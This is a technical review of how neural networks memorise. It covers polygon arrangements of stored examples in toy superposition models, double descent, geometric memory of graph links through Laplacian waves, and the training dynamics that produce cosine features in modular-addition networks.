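A feature is a property of the input that can be present or absent. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving those features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small networks with unlimited training data. Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples.

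Each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten features are active at once. The researchers then scaled every example to length 1. The network compresses an example x to a hidden vector h of only two numbers and tries to rebuild x from it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The grid W has two rows and 10,000 columns. The decoder reuses W in transposed form (Wᵀ), so the weights are "tied". The vector b holds one bias for each feature. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′ over 50,000 updates, each using the whole training set, with a weight decay of 0.01.

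Each feature's position in the plane of the two hidden numbers is its column of W, and each training example's position is its hidden vector. For small T, the features were scattered irregularly, while the examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. Henighan and colleagues concluded that the network treats each training example as a feature of its own and stores the examples in superposition.

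### What the cosines describe

Number the corners 0 to T − 1 in order round the polygon, and let r be its radius. Up to a rotation, example j then has the hidden vector

hⱼ = (r cos(2πj/T), r sin(2πj/T)).

As functions of the example index j, the two coordinates are a cosine and a sine of frequency 1, the lowest nonzero frequency. The inner product of examples i and j is r² cos(2π(i − j)/T), which depends only on i − j. For T = 5 and r = 1, the first row of the matrix of inner products is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, and each later row is the one above it shifted cyclically by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant. The DFT diagonalises every circulant matrix because it diagonalises cyclic shifts. Here all the energy is at frequency 1, split equally between the cosine and the sine.

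Part of this result would hold even if the points did not form a polygon, because the inner products of any T points in a plane form a matrix with at most two non-zero eigenvalues. There are therefore two directions because the bottleneck has two hidden numbers, and these directions are waves because the points are evenly spaced.

The examples were numbered by their order around the polygon. If they share no features, swapping the examples at any two corners gives a network with exactly the same loss. Thirty examples can go around a polygon in about 4 × 10³⁰ different orders, and the random initial weights determine which one appears. A DFT over the examples in data-file order would typically return noise. The wave thus shows only that the points are evenly spaced, whereas positions in geometric memory reflect relations between the items.

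### Why even spacing wins

The effect of a polygon arrangement follows from the model's formula. The calculation here is not from the paper. It assumes that no two training examples share a feature, which is nearly true for small T because only about one pair in a hundred does.

Let W be the sum of the outer products hⱼxⱼᵀ, the same form as an associative memory, with points in the plane as the stored answers. For input xᵢ, the hidden vector is then hᵢ. The decoder returns a mixture of all the stored examples, each weighted by the inner product hⱼ·hᵢ. Consider a feature that has the value v in example j and is absent from the others. Its output for example i is

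ReLU(v hⱼ·hᵢ + b).

This should be v when i = j and zero otherwise. A suitable bias exists if |hⱼ|² exceeds hⱼ·hᵢ by at least 1 for every i ≠ j. For points on a circle of radius r whose nearest neighbours are an angle δ apart, the condition becomes r²(1 − cos δ) ≥ 1.

| | T = 5 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between neighbours | 72° | 3.6° |
| Cosine of that angle | 0.309 | 0.998 |
| Other examples with positive interference | 2 | 48 |
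| Squared error at radius 1 without biases | 0.19 | 24 |
| Smallest radius for an exact copy | 1.20 | 22.5 |
| Feature with v = 0.4: signal on its own example | 0.58 | 202.7 |
| The same feature: signal on a neighbouring example | 0.18 | 202.3 |
| Bias that this feature needs | −0.18 | −202.3 |

Interference from examples more than 90° away is negative, so the ReLU removes it. For the pentagon, this leaves only the two neighbours, and a small bias cancels their contribution. With 100 examples, each one receives positive interference from 48 others. Without biases and at radius 1, the squared error would be 24 times that of outputting all zeros. A larger radius and much larger biases solve the problem in principle, since the output is then the difference between 202.7 and 202.3.

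The closest pair of points determines how large the radius has to be. The T gaps between neighbours add up to 360°, so the smallest gap is at most 360°/T, and it equals 360°/T only when the points are evenly spaced. The regular polygon therefore needs the smallest radius of all arrangements on one circle, and so the smallest weights, which weight decay favours. An uneven arrangement can also store the examples exactly, but it needs a larger radius and larger weights. If two of five points were only 36° apart, for instance, the radius would have to be 2.29 instead of the 1.20 needed for a regular pentagon.

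Henighan and colleagues state that polygons allow this network to memorise any number of orthogonal examples of length 1, given unlimited numerical precision. In the calculation, the radius grows in proportion to T and the biases in proportion to T². At T = 100, a hidden vector 0.1% too long would change the output from 0.4 to 0.6. The trained networks eventually departed from the ideal solution, as the lengths of their hidden vectors peaked at around T = 30.

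Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the two-dimensional experiments in a comment that Henighan and colleagues published with their paper. He found that the total norm of the biases was smaller than that of the weights for small T and larger for somewhat larger T. The same change occurs in the ideal polygon at T = 7.

Training doesn't always produce a single polygon. Henighan and colleagues occasionally saw the examples split between two circles of different radii, with wide angular gaps between the points on one circle and those on the other. The gaps are necessary because a point on the inner circle must extend further in its own direction than any other point does. In some experiments, they trained several networks and kept the one with the lowest training loss, which makes clean polygons more common in the results than across all the runs.

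### Equal lengths and tied weights

The polygon is regular partly because the researchers gave all the examples the same length. With tied weights, an example of length ℓ needs a margin of ℓ² instead of 1 in the condition above. If the lengths differed, a regular polygon large enough for the longest example would still store them all, but the shorter examples would have larger margins than they need. Moving those examples inwards would reduce the weights, so the arrangement with the smallest weights would no longer be regular.

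A decoder with separate weights can also compensate for differences in length. Henighan and colleagues note that the hidden vectors then generally differ in length and don't quite form perfect polygons. They consider separate weights more typical of real networks. They say they chose their set-up to produce the most extreme version of the phenomenon, so exact polygons shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

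Lengths matter even more if the same item can appear at different sizes. In the 100-gon, a feature with v = 1 has an output of about (507 × input size) − 506, so any input smaller than 0.998 would produce zero. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied inputs with one active feature whose size varies uniformly between 0 and 1. They proved that regular polygons with five to eight features are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction and training can pause or settle. For 9 to 203 features, they found no such polygon containing all the features unless the number of features was a multiple of four. Large polygons with an arbitrary number of corners therefore seem to depend on items of fixed size, such as stored training examples, whereas features normally vary in size.

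### More than two hidden dimensions

With m hidden dimensions, the condition for exact storage stays the same, but the points can spread over a sphere. If all the points have the same radius, the optimal arrangement makes the smallest angle between any two of them as large as possible. Finding this arrangement is the Tammes problem, which has simple solutions only for some numbers of points.

The same arrangements occur in the theory of classifiers, where each class has a vector on a sphere and training spreads these vectors out. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) proves that the best class vectors in two dimensions are evenly spaced round the circle, with the same cosine and sine coordinates as above. In m dimensions, the best vectors for at most m + 1 classes form a simplex, in which every pair is equally far apart. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*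 (2026) covers m + 2 to 2m classes and shows that the best vectors are again exactly the solutions of the Tammes problem. Any selection from the 2m points at ±1 on the coordinate axes is one such solution. These theorems concern class vectors, not the hidden vectors of an autoencoder, but both lead to the same geometry problem.

The single cosine results from squeezing the examples into a plane, and it becomes less distinct as dimensions are added. Five examples in four dimensions form a simplex, in which every pair has the same inner product, so the DFT along the examples has equal energy at every non-zero frequency however they are numbered. For eight examples in four dimensions, placed at ±1 on the axes, a suitable numbering gives frequencies 1 and 3 equal energy and the other frequencies none. Twelve points in three dimensions spread out best as the corners of an icosahedron, and no numbering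 of them makes the matrix of inner products circulant.

A wide hidden layer can also store examples without any superposition. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) analyses two-layer ReLU networks that remove noise from images. Its theory predicts that, under certain conditions on the data, the weight columns store the training images if there are at least as many hidden neurons as images. Each training image then activates one neuron and almost no others. The paper shows the predicted weights in a network trained on five photographs of faces. Plotted against example number, each neuron's activity is close to a single spike, which has a flat Fourier spectrum.

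Networks for modular addition have hundreds of hidden neurons, so they resemble these wide networks more than the two-dimensional one. Their training pairs also overlap whenever they share a number, so the calculation for orthogonal examples gives no reason to expect memorised pairs to form polygons.

### From stored examples to stored features

As T grows, the network stops storing examples and starts to store features. Henighan and colleagues followed this with a measure of how much of the hidden space an item has to itself:

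Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1. For a regular polygon in two dimensions, D is 2/T, and the examples followed this value while T was small. With several thousand examples, five features instead had large values and formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The hidden vectors of most examples then traced out the same pentagon, because most examples contain at most one of the five features.

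The small-data and large-data networks can both have a pentagon with the same cosine coordinates, so a regular polygon does not by itself show memorisation. One has to check whether training examples or features are at its corners.

Between these two regimes, the positions were disordered and the test loss (the average squared error on new examples) rose before it fell again. This is a form of double descent, in which more data or a larger network temporarily makes performance on unseen examples worse. According to Jermyn, the disordered range in the original results began at about 700 examples and feature learning began at about 5,000. In his replication, they began at about 100 and 20,000. The peak loss differed far more, at about 1.01 in the original results and up to 5,000 in his. Neither he nor the original researchers found the reason.

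An output of all zeros has a loss of 1, because every example has length 1, so the original peak of 1.01 is only 1% worse than outputting zeros. Each feature accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the total energy, so even perfect copies of five features would reduce the loss by only 0.05%.

The polygon solution also suggests why the loss starts near 1 and then rises. At T = 30, on average only 0.3 of the ten active features in an unseen example also occur in the training set, so the example's hidden vector stays close to the centre and the negative biases keep the outputs at zero. At T = 700, about five of the ten features occur in training, each in a different stored example. Large weights combine fragments of these stored examples, and the biases no longer cancel the result.

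In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with 1,000 features, each active with probability 0.01, and only 3,000 updates. They averaged over five random initialisations for each of 22 training-set sizes.

| Training examples | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
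| 500 | 0.96 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The sensitivity of the outputs to small input changes also peaked at 500 examples and closely tracked the test loss across all dataset sizes (correlation 0.98). This fits the explanation that large weights cause the peak. But the training loss at the peak was 0.96, so the network was hardly memorising any more. After such short training, it stored even 15 examples poorly, although the polygon solution could in principle store them exactly. At 40,000 examples, its test loss was 0.9932, slightly worse than the 0.9924 that Sun and colleagues obtained by always outputting the average training example. The fall in test loss after the peak is therefore not good evidence that the network had learned useful features.

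Henighan and colleagues also found the peak in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. With four hidden dimensions, longer training raised the peak and a weight decay of 1 removed it. The peak appeared even though the training targets contained no errors. The researchers attribute it to the compression itself, because a linear map can't fit 10,000 features into two numbers without loss.

Jermyn tested what determines the training set size at which networks begin to learn features. Changing the weight decay didn't affect this size, which counts against the idea that a network switches to learning features when its weights become too small to hold more examples. The size did depend on how often features occur. Networks with two hidden dimensions began to learn features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training set, though the pattern was less clear with more dimensions.

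### Hobbhahn's replication and repeated examples

Marius Hobbhahn replicated most of the findings with a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often. He saw very similar arrangements of features and hidden vectors, and test loss peaked at a tenth of the original training-set size, as Jermyn's rule predicts. Hobbhahn also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the two layers. This ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, so the hidden vectors can't form a circle around the origin. Instead, the biases shifted the vectors into the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, and near the transition the vectors formed a horseshoe. The change from examples to features thus seems more robust than the regular polygon.

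Memorised examples and features can also share one polygon. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn features, and included one example five times. The repeated example occupied one corner of the pentagon, and four features occupied the others. Each additional repeated example displaced another feature. When more than five examples were repeated, five of them took all the corners.

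Jermyn estimated how many repeats this takes by comparing how much each option reduces the loss. With N features, each active with probability q and a typical size A, learning one feature reduces the total training loss by roughly ATq. An example has about Nq active features, so memorising one that appears R times reduces the loss by roughly RNAq. Memorising is therefore better if R exceeds T/N, up to a constant factor. In his experiments, the boundary was near 0.4 T/N for larger values of T/N, although the data were noisy. For small values, networks needed more than T/N repeats. Two or three copies generally made no difference.

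Chris Olah, one of the original authors, looked for memorised examples in a slightly more realistic network, a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons. He adapted the measure D by choosing, for each example, the direction in which it stands out most from the others. Most examples had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be oddly drawn digits. Hobbhahn replicated this with small deviations. Olah calls the evidence "far from conclusive". A high value shows that an example has a direction largely to itself, but not that the memorised digits form a polygon or any other regular figure.

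## The view that memorised associations follow the smooth waves of a graph

In the polygon experiments, the order of the corners was arbitrary because the stored examples were unrelated. Facts can also overlap. A network that memorises "A is next to B" and "B is next to C" has stored two facts that share B, and many such facts form a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained some networks only on the links of a graph. The node vectors these networks learned still reflected distances across the whole graph, including between nodes that had never appeared together. The researchers call this geometric memory. In an associative memory, by contrast, the item vectors can be arbitrary because a separate weight matrix stores the pairs. On a simple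 path or ring, geometric memory produces cosines, although the data contain no arithmetic rule.

### Finding a path through memorised links

The main test uses a "path-star" graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start at one central node. One such graph has 10,000 paths, each with five nodes besides the centre, for about 50,000 nodes in total. In some training examples, the networks receive a node and must output one of its neighbours. Together, these examples cover every link in both directions. In other examples, the networks receive the last node of a path and must output the whole path, starting from the centre. The networks trained on whole-path examples for 75% of the paths and were tested on the rest.

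The hard part is the first step away from the centre, because after that each node has only one way forward. A random guess among 10,000 paths is right 0.01% of the time. A network with only a lookup table would have to trace the path back from its last node, one link at a time, before it could choose the first step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn such a chain without any help on the intermediate steps should grow exponentially with its length. They acknowledge that existing proofs don't cover this task.

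A 12-layer transformer with 384 coordinates per node nevertheless predicted the first step on unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. A similar-sized Mamba, a sequence model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention, did the same. Both succeeded even when the loss on the path examples counted only the first step. In both networks, the vector for a path's last node was more similar to the vector for that path's first node than to those for the first nodes of other paths. A network can therefore choose the neighbour of the centre that best matches the given node, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

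When the researchers froze the node vectors at random values, the transformer failed to find paths even after 50,000 epochs. This suggests that learned vectors are essential for finding paths, but only if the frozen network had still memorised the individual links. *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), a small, informal reproduction using star graphs with ten paths, reports about 60% accuracy on paths with trainable vectors. With frozen vectors, the network got 0% of the paths and only 0.5% of the links right, so it had almost no stored links to chain together.

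### Waves on a path and on a ring

The graph Laplacian makes it possible to speak of waves on any graph. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of neighbours. The Laplacian is L = D − A. If every node i has a value vᵢ, multiplying by L gives

(Lv)ᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ), with j running over the neighbours of i.

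An eigenvector of L is a set of values that this operation only multiplies by a constant λ, its eigenvalue. If the squares of these values add up to 1, λ equals the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all links. A small eigenvalue therefore means neighbours have similar values, so the eigenvector varies smoothly over the graph. On a connected graph, the smoothest eigenvector is constant, with λ = 0.

For a path of n nodes, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the eigenvectors are cosines:

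vⱼ = cos(πk(j + ½)/n), with λ = 2 − 2 cos(πk/n) and k = 0, …, n − 1.

With n = 4 and k = 1, the values are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, and λ is 0.59. At the first node, the difference from its only neighbour is 0.54, which equals 0.59 × 0.92, as required. This wave completes half a cycle along the path, whereas the components of an ordinary DFT complete whole cycles. On a long path, the DFT therefore assigns 72% of the wave's energy to frequency 1 and gives an IPR of about 0.27 instead of 0.50. The scores used for modular addition would therefore understate how regular such an embedding is.

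On a ring of n nodes, the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian are the Fourier waves cos(2πkj/n) and sin(2πkj/n), with eigenvalues λ = 2 − 2 cos(2πk/n). One of the test graphs is a ring with n = 15.

| Frequency k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of L | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.38 | 2.21 | 3.00 | 3.62 | 3.96 |
| Eigenvalue of A | 1.83 | 1.34 | 0.62 | −0.21 | −1.00 | −1.62 | −1.96 |

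If each node's vector contains only the sine and cosine of frequency 1, the nodes lie on a circle in their original order. The cosine similarity is 0.91 between neighbours, 0.67 between nodes two steps apart and −0.98 between nodes seven steps apart. The training data contain only the links between neighbours, but similarity also decreases with distance across all the other pairs.

A ring also shows why researchers have to look for waves in the node vectors rather than in the stored table. The ring's adjacency matrix has the same Fourier eigenvectors as its Laplacian, so even a pure lookup table of the 15 links has an uneven spectrum. Of the table's non-constant energy, 26% is at frequency 1, 29% at frequency 7 and less than 1% at frequency 4. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the node vectors point along each eigenvector and compare the result with the graph's eigenvalues.

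### How training can smooth the vectors

The waves are clearest in a simple model based on Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. Each node i has one trainable vector vᵢ, and the score for node j as its neighbour is the inner product of vᵢ and vⱼ. There is no weight matrix between the two vectors, so the usual kind of associative memory is impossible. The researchers trained this model with cross-entropy on the direct links of four small graphs: a ring, a 4 × 4 grid, a star with four paths and an irregular graph in two pieces. Each vector had 100 coordinates, far more than any of the graphs needed, but the ring's vectors ended up spanning only two directions, the sine and cosine of frequency 1.

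Earlier theories of such models derived a preference for slow waves from a narrow embedding, from penalties on the weights or from training on nodes several steps apart. None of these was present here. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead start from the update rule. If V is the table of node vectors and P contains the model's current probabilities, one step of gradient descent changes V by

ΔV = ηCV, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ,

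where η is the learning rate. If the initial vectors are nearly orthogonal and long enough, each node assigns almost all the probability to itself, and P is close to the identity matrix. On the ring, the update then becomes

Δvᵢ = η(vᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ₊₁ − 2vᵢ).

Every node moves towards the average of its two neighbours, much as heat evens out along a metal ring. Each wave shrinks at a rate proportional to its Laplacian eigenvalue, so the frequency-7 wave initially shrinks 23 times as fast as the frequency-1 wave.

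The smoothing stops before the circle collapses because P changes as the vectors become more alike. For the ring, with only frequency 1 left, the update is zero when the circle has a radius of about 2.46 (this calculation is not from the paper). A small amount of any faster wave in an unused coordinate would still shrink, which explains why the other 98 coordinates add nothing. For general graphs, the researchers offer a partial argument based on what they observed in training. They leave open which solution the model reaches, under what conditions and how quickly.

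At that radius, each node assigns a probability of 40% to itself, 24% to each true neighbour and 5% to each node two steps away. The true neighbours rank highest after the node itself, so the links can be recovered, but the memory is imprecise. A lookup table could give each neighbour nearly 50%.

Networks with a middle layer, or with separate input and output vectors, can correct each node's high score for itself by using fast waves, in which neighbours have opposite signs. Giving such a wave a negative weight lowers a node's score for itself and raises its scores for its neighbours. The negative eigenvalues of A in the table show how useful this is, since −1.96 at frequency 7 is larger in size than 1.83 at frequency 1. The learned vectors then zigzag, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Adding a link from each node to itself largely removed the zigzags. On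 a ring, fast and slow waves both belong to the Fourier basis, so "wave-like" describes these deeper networks better than "smooth".

The transformers' vectors were also less orderly than those of the Node2Vec model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer has the same bias toward slow waves but combines it with some associative memory. An analysis of the two-layer model can't test this, because that model has no associative memory.

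### Why the network doesn't just use a lookup table

Networks can develop this geometry without path-finding examples, which might otherwise explain why they learn distances. When the researchers trained networks on the links alone, the two ends of each path still had similar vectors, and the pattern was even stronger in Mamba. After brief further training on the first step, a transformer that had memorised only the links reached high accuracy on unseen paths, though the accuracy soon fell again.

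On the small graphs, the plain linear network can store the links arbitrarily, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the geometry. The researchers showed this by freezing the node vectors at random values and training one matrix between them, which was enough to memorise every link. Weight decay and dropout aren't necessary for the geometry either, but whether it appears depends on the training conditions. The results here are for the linear network on the ring, with 512 coordinates per node and 10,000 training steps.

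| Initial node vectors (standard deviation) | Learning rate | Weight decay or dropout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | none | clear geometry |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | none | weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | none | associative storage |
| 1 | 0.1 | none | more geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | weight decay of 10 | more geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | dropout of 0.4 | more geometric, with zigzags |

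When the same network was trained on the same data with large initial vectors and a low learning rate, its vectors stayed nearly orthogonal and it stored the associations as a lookup table. This result supports the qualifier "tend to" in the paper's title.

Gradient descent seems to reach a lookup table more easily than a geometry. With frozen vectors and a learning rate of 0.1, the wide linear network memorised the links in two steps, whereas the geometry took 100 to 200 steps at lower rates. Speed alone therefore can't explain the outcome, although these figures come from separate runs with different trainable parts and don't show one network switching from a table to a geometry.

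Finally, the geometry might be more compact than a lookup table, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that on sparse graphs such as rings and path-stars, a table needs at most about twice as much as the geometry, whether measured in bits or by the size of the weights. A table's memory grows with the number of links, while the memory for node vectors grows with the number of nodes. A ring has as many links as nodes, and a path-star has one fewer link than nodes. The weight measure leaves out the table's own node vectors, which a network with trainable vectors would also have to keep small. On dense graphs, the geometry could be much more compact than a table.

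A network can represent a lookup table, find it quickly and store it about as compactly as a geometry, yet it often learns the geometry instead. The researchers call this the "memorization puzzle" and suggest that a subtler measure of complexity, such as the flatness of the loss, might still explain it.

### Is it still memorisation?

If memorisation means fitting examples in a way that doesn't help with unseen ones, whether a network memorises depends on which examples one counts. A network that finds unseen paths generalises on the path-finding task, but it still memorises the links, because in these graphs whether two nodes are neighbours can't be worked out from the other links.

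A 15-node ring with one link missing is a path, and the slowest wave of a path is highest at one end and lowest at the other. A network trained on the 14 remaining links would place the two end nodes far apart, although they were neighbours in the original ring. The geometry arranges the stored links but can't restore the missing one. In modular addition, by contrast, the learned rule fills in the missing entries correctly.

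Word statistics are different because they contain a lot of redundancy. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on how often it occurs near other words. Embedding models learn the strongest eigenvectors of a matrix that compares these frequencies with those expected by chance. For the months, each entry depends mainly on the interval between two months, so the matrix is nearly circulant and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, and the months' vectors form a circle.

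The researchers then removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, except for the ambiguous word "May", and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the frequencies that had been removed. The model generalised to these unseen pairs because many other words carry the same information about the time of year. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Unlike the ring experiments, this generalisation also requires a limited number of coordinates (1,000 for a vocabulary of 25,000 words), since a model with one coordinate per word could reproduce the gaps.

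### What remains of Fourier structure on irregular graphs

Every graph has Laplacian eigenvectors, and some authors call an expansion in them a graph Fourier transform. As with the DFT, the expansion is informative about the network only if it is strongly concentrated on a few eigenvectors. Those eigenvectors are sines and cosines only on regular graphs.

Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors for the 48 contiguous US states, which are irregularly spaced, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the map but are not exact waves, and they found similar patterns in word embeddings and language models. Calendar years form a line with two ends, and for these they derived sines and cosines that don't complete a whole number of cycles. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other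 symmetries. Items arranged in a ring give Fourier waves, while items arranged on a sphere, such as objects in the night sky, give spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on a sphere.

Even on the path-star graph, waves explain little of the main result. The slowest non-constant eigenvectors of L = D − A are zero at the centre and rise along each path as sin(πj/11) for j = 1 to 5, about a quarter of a cycle. Each path has its own factor multiplying this curve, and the factors can take any values that add up to zero. With 10,000 paths, this gives 9,999 independent eigenvectors, all equally smooth. Path-finding depends on these factors, which have no wave-like pattern, because they distinguish one path from another.

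Networks can also store facts in a structured way without waves. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to memorise random facts, such as each person's birthplace and occupation. Each person's vector was approximately a sum of vectors for that person's attributes, and the hidden neurons selected the requested attribute. The same neurons worked without retraining when given new person vectors for a new set of facts, so they had not stored the original facts. The number of coordinates each person vector needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. As in geometric memory, these vectors reflect the stored facts, but random facts have no order along which a wave could run.

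The graph view has a similar limit in modular addition. Facts of the form "the number after 5 is 6" would link the numbers into a ring, and smoothing would favour frequency 1. But in a full addition table, every number occurs with every other, so a graph linking numbers that occur together has the same Laplacian eigenvalue for all non-constant waves, and smoothing does not single out any of them. At ρ = 0.3, about half of the links are present, at random, and the eigenvectors are unrelated to the order of the numbers. That order appears only when one also considers the answers, which a graph of input pairs omits.

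## Why training produces cosines, and when it should not

Summing a neuron's activity over pairs with the same answer aligns its phases. On the complete table, these sums also keep the frequencies separate, and several theorems describe how each neuron then becomes a single cosine. Missing pairs and wrong labels mix the frequencies, so the theory is strongest for the complete table. That table leaves no unseen pairs, so memorising it is no different from generalising.

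### Shifting the addition table

Adding s to every first number, t to every second number and s + t to every answer leaves the complete table with the same set of facts. Since one-hot inputs have no built-in order, training updates a network and a copy with correspondingly shifted weights in exactly the same way, apart from the shift. This symmetry restricts the form the updates can take.

For a squaring neuron, the relevant part of the first output update is the convolution Σₐ uₐ v_{c−a} of its input weights. For p = 5, the first three updates are

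Δw₀ = u₀v₀ + u₄v₁ + u₃v₂ + u₂v₃ + u₁v₄

Δw₁ = u₁v₀ + u₀v₁ + u₄v₂ + u₃v₃ + u₂v₄

Δw₂ = u₂v₀ + u₁v₁ + u₀v₂ + u₄v₃ + u₃v₄

Each row in the grid of u's is the row above shifted one place to the right, so the grid is circulant. A wave in v therefore produces a wave of the same frequency in Δw. For example, if both input lists are cos(2πj/5), the update is 2.5 cos(2πc/5).

Now remove the pair (0, 0) from the training set. Δw₀ loses the term u₀v₀ = 1, and the update becomes

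−0.2 + 2.1 cos(2πc/5) − 0.4 cos(4πc/5).

The update now pushes on frequency 2, although neither input list contained it. Each missing pair subtracts a spike from the update, and a spike has a flat spectrum, so it affects every frequency. A wrong label moves a term to another row, which subtracts one spike and adds another.

The effect depends strongly on the weights. The table shows how much of the non-constant energy in the first output update has the form that training on the complete data table would produce. The figures are approximate calculations for a squaring neuron and don't come from the papers. They include the squares of uₐ and v_b, which add the same amount to every answer on the complete data table but act as noise on a partial one.

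| Setting | Random input weights | Pure cosines as input weights |
|---|---|---|
| p = 97, ρ = 0.3, separate input weights (as in Swaroop's networks) | 13% | 90% |
| p = 23, ρ = 0.75, shared input weights (as in the networks of He and colleagues) | 67% | 94% |

Missing pairs hardly disturb a clean wave, because the wave's contributions reinforce each other and the errors do not. Random weights are disturbed much more. Missing pairs therefore hinder wave formation mainly at the start, and much more at ρ = 0.3 than at ρ = 0.75.

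Even on the complete table, the frequencies stay separate only if the weights are small enough for the network to give all answers nearly equal probability. Otherwise, the neurons influence one another's updates. ReLU also leaks some energy to multiples of a neuron's own frequency, though He et al. calculate that this leakage falls with the square of the multiple.

### Why one frequency wins in each neuron

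If the frequencies merely evolved separately, a neuron could keep its random mixture of waves. One frequency takes over because strong waves grow disproportionately fast. Let û, v̂ and ŵ be the complex DFT values of a neuron's three lists at one frequency. For smooth activation functions and small weights, Wang and colleagues derive

û′ = C ŵ v̂* − λû, v̂′ = C ŵ û* − λv̂, ŵ′ = C û v̂ − λŵ,

where the prime denotes the rate of change, the star the complex conjugate, λ the strength of weight decay and C a positive constant. If the three values have the same size r and satisfy the phase-sum relation, all three equations reduce to r′ = Cr² − λr.

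Without weight decay, the solution is r(t) = r₀/(1 − Cr₀t), which becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start with amplitudes of 1 and 0.8, so the stronger has 61% of their combined energy. When the stronger has grown tenfold, the weaker has reached only 2.9, and the stronger has 92% of the energy. When the stronger has grown a hundredfold, it has 99.9% of the energy. The equations no longer hold for such large weights, but they show how a small initial advantage can let one frequency dominate the neuron.

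With weight decay, a wave grows only if r₀ exceeds λ/C. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few whose weights grew had concentrated spectra.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derive the same preference for single waves with a different argument. They approximate training from very small weights by two alternating steps. While a neuron's weights are near zero, they turn toward the direction that correlates best with the network's remaining error. When one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, all the active neurons adjust until they can't reduce the loss further. For squaring neurons trained on the complete table with a squared-error loss, they prove that the correlation is highest when the neuron's three lists are cosines of one frequency with suitably matched phases, and that there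 are no other local maxima where a neuron could get stuck.

The correlation is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three amplitudes. If a neuron splits a fixed total energy equally among n frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √n and each product by a factor of n√n. The sum of the n products is therefore smaller by a factor of √n than with a single frequency, which makes it 29% smaller for two frequencies.

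Kunin and colleagues also predict the order in which a network learns the frequencies. In their set-up, each number a is encoded as a fixed list shifted by a places, and the network learns the strongest frequency of that list first. They confirmed this for p = 20 with 18 neurons and a list made of three cosines, each twice as strong as the next. The usual experiments use a one-hot list, which is a single spike in which all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no order for them. The order must then depend on the random initial weights.

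He and colleagues analyse that tie-break for networks with shared input weights. At each frequency, let α and φ be the amplitude and phase of a neuron's input weights, and β and ψ those of its output weights. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ, which is zero when the phase-sum relation holds. While the weights are small,

α′ = 2pαβ cos D, β′ = pα² cos D, D′ = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases imply a plus.) The misalignment always moves towards zero, and the amplitudes grow once it is below 90°. If all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery, because the random starting weights determine the winner. When the initial amplitudes also vary, a larger one improves a frequency's chance of winning.

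The equations also show that a wave's phases can align before the wave has grown much. With equal starting amplitudes, its misalignment can fall from 60° to 5° while its output amplitude grows by only about 80% (this calculation is not from the paper).

### What the theorems cover

These results concern the beginning of training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, study the best possible end point, the network with the largest margin on the complete table for a fixed total size of the weights. The margin is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. For the sum of two numbers, they prove that 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, or 384 for p = 97, are enough to reach the maximum margin. In the resulting network, every neuron's weights are single-frequency cosines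 that satisfy the phase-sum relation, and the neurons together use all frequencies.

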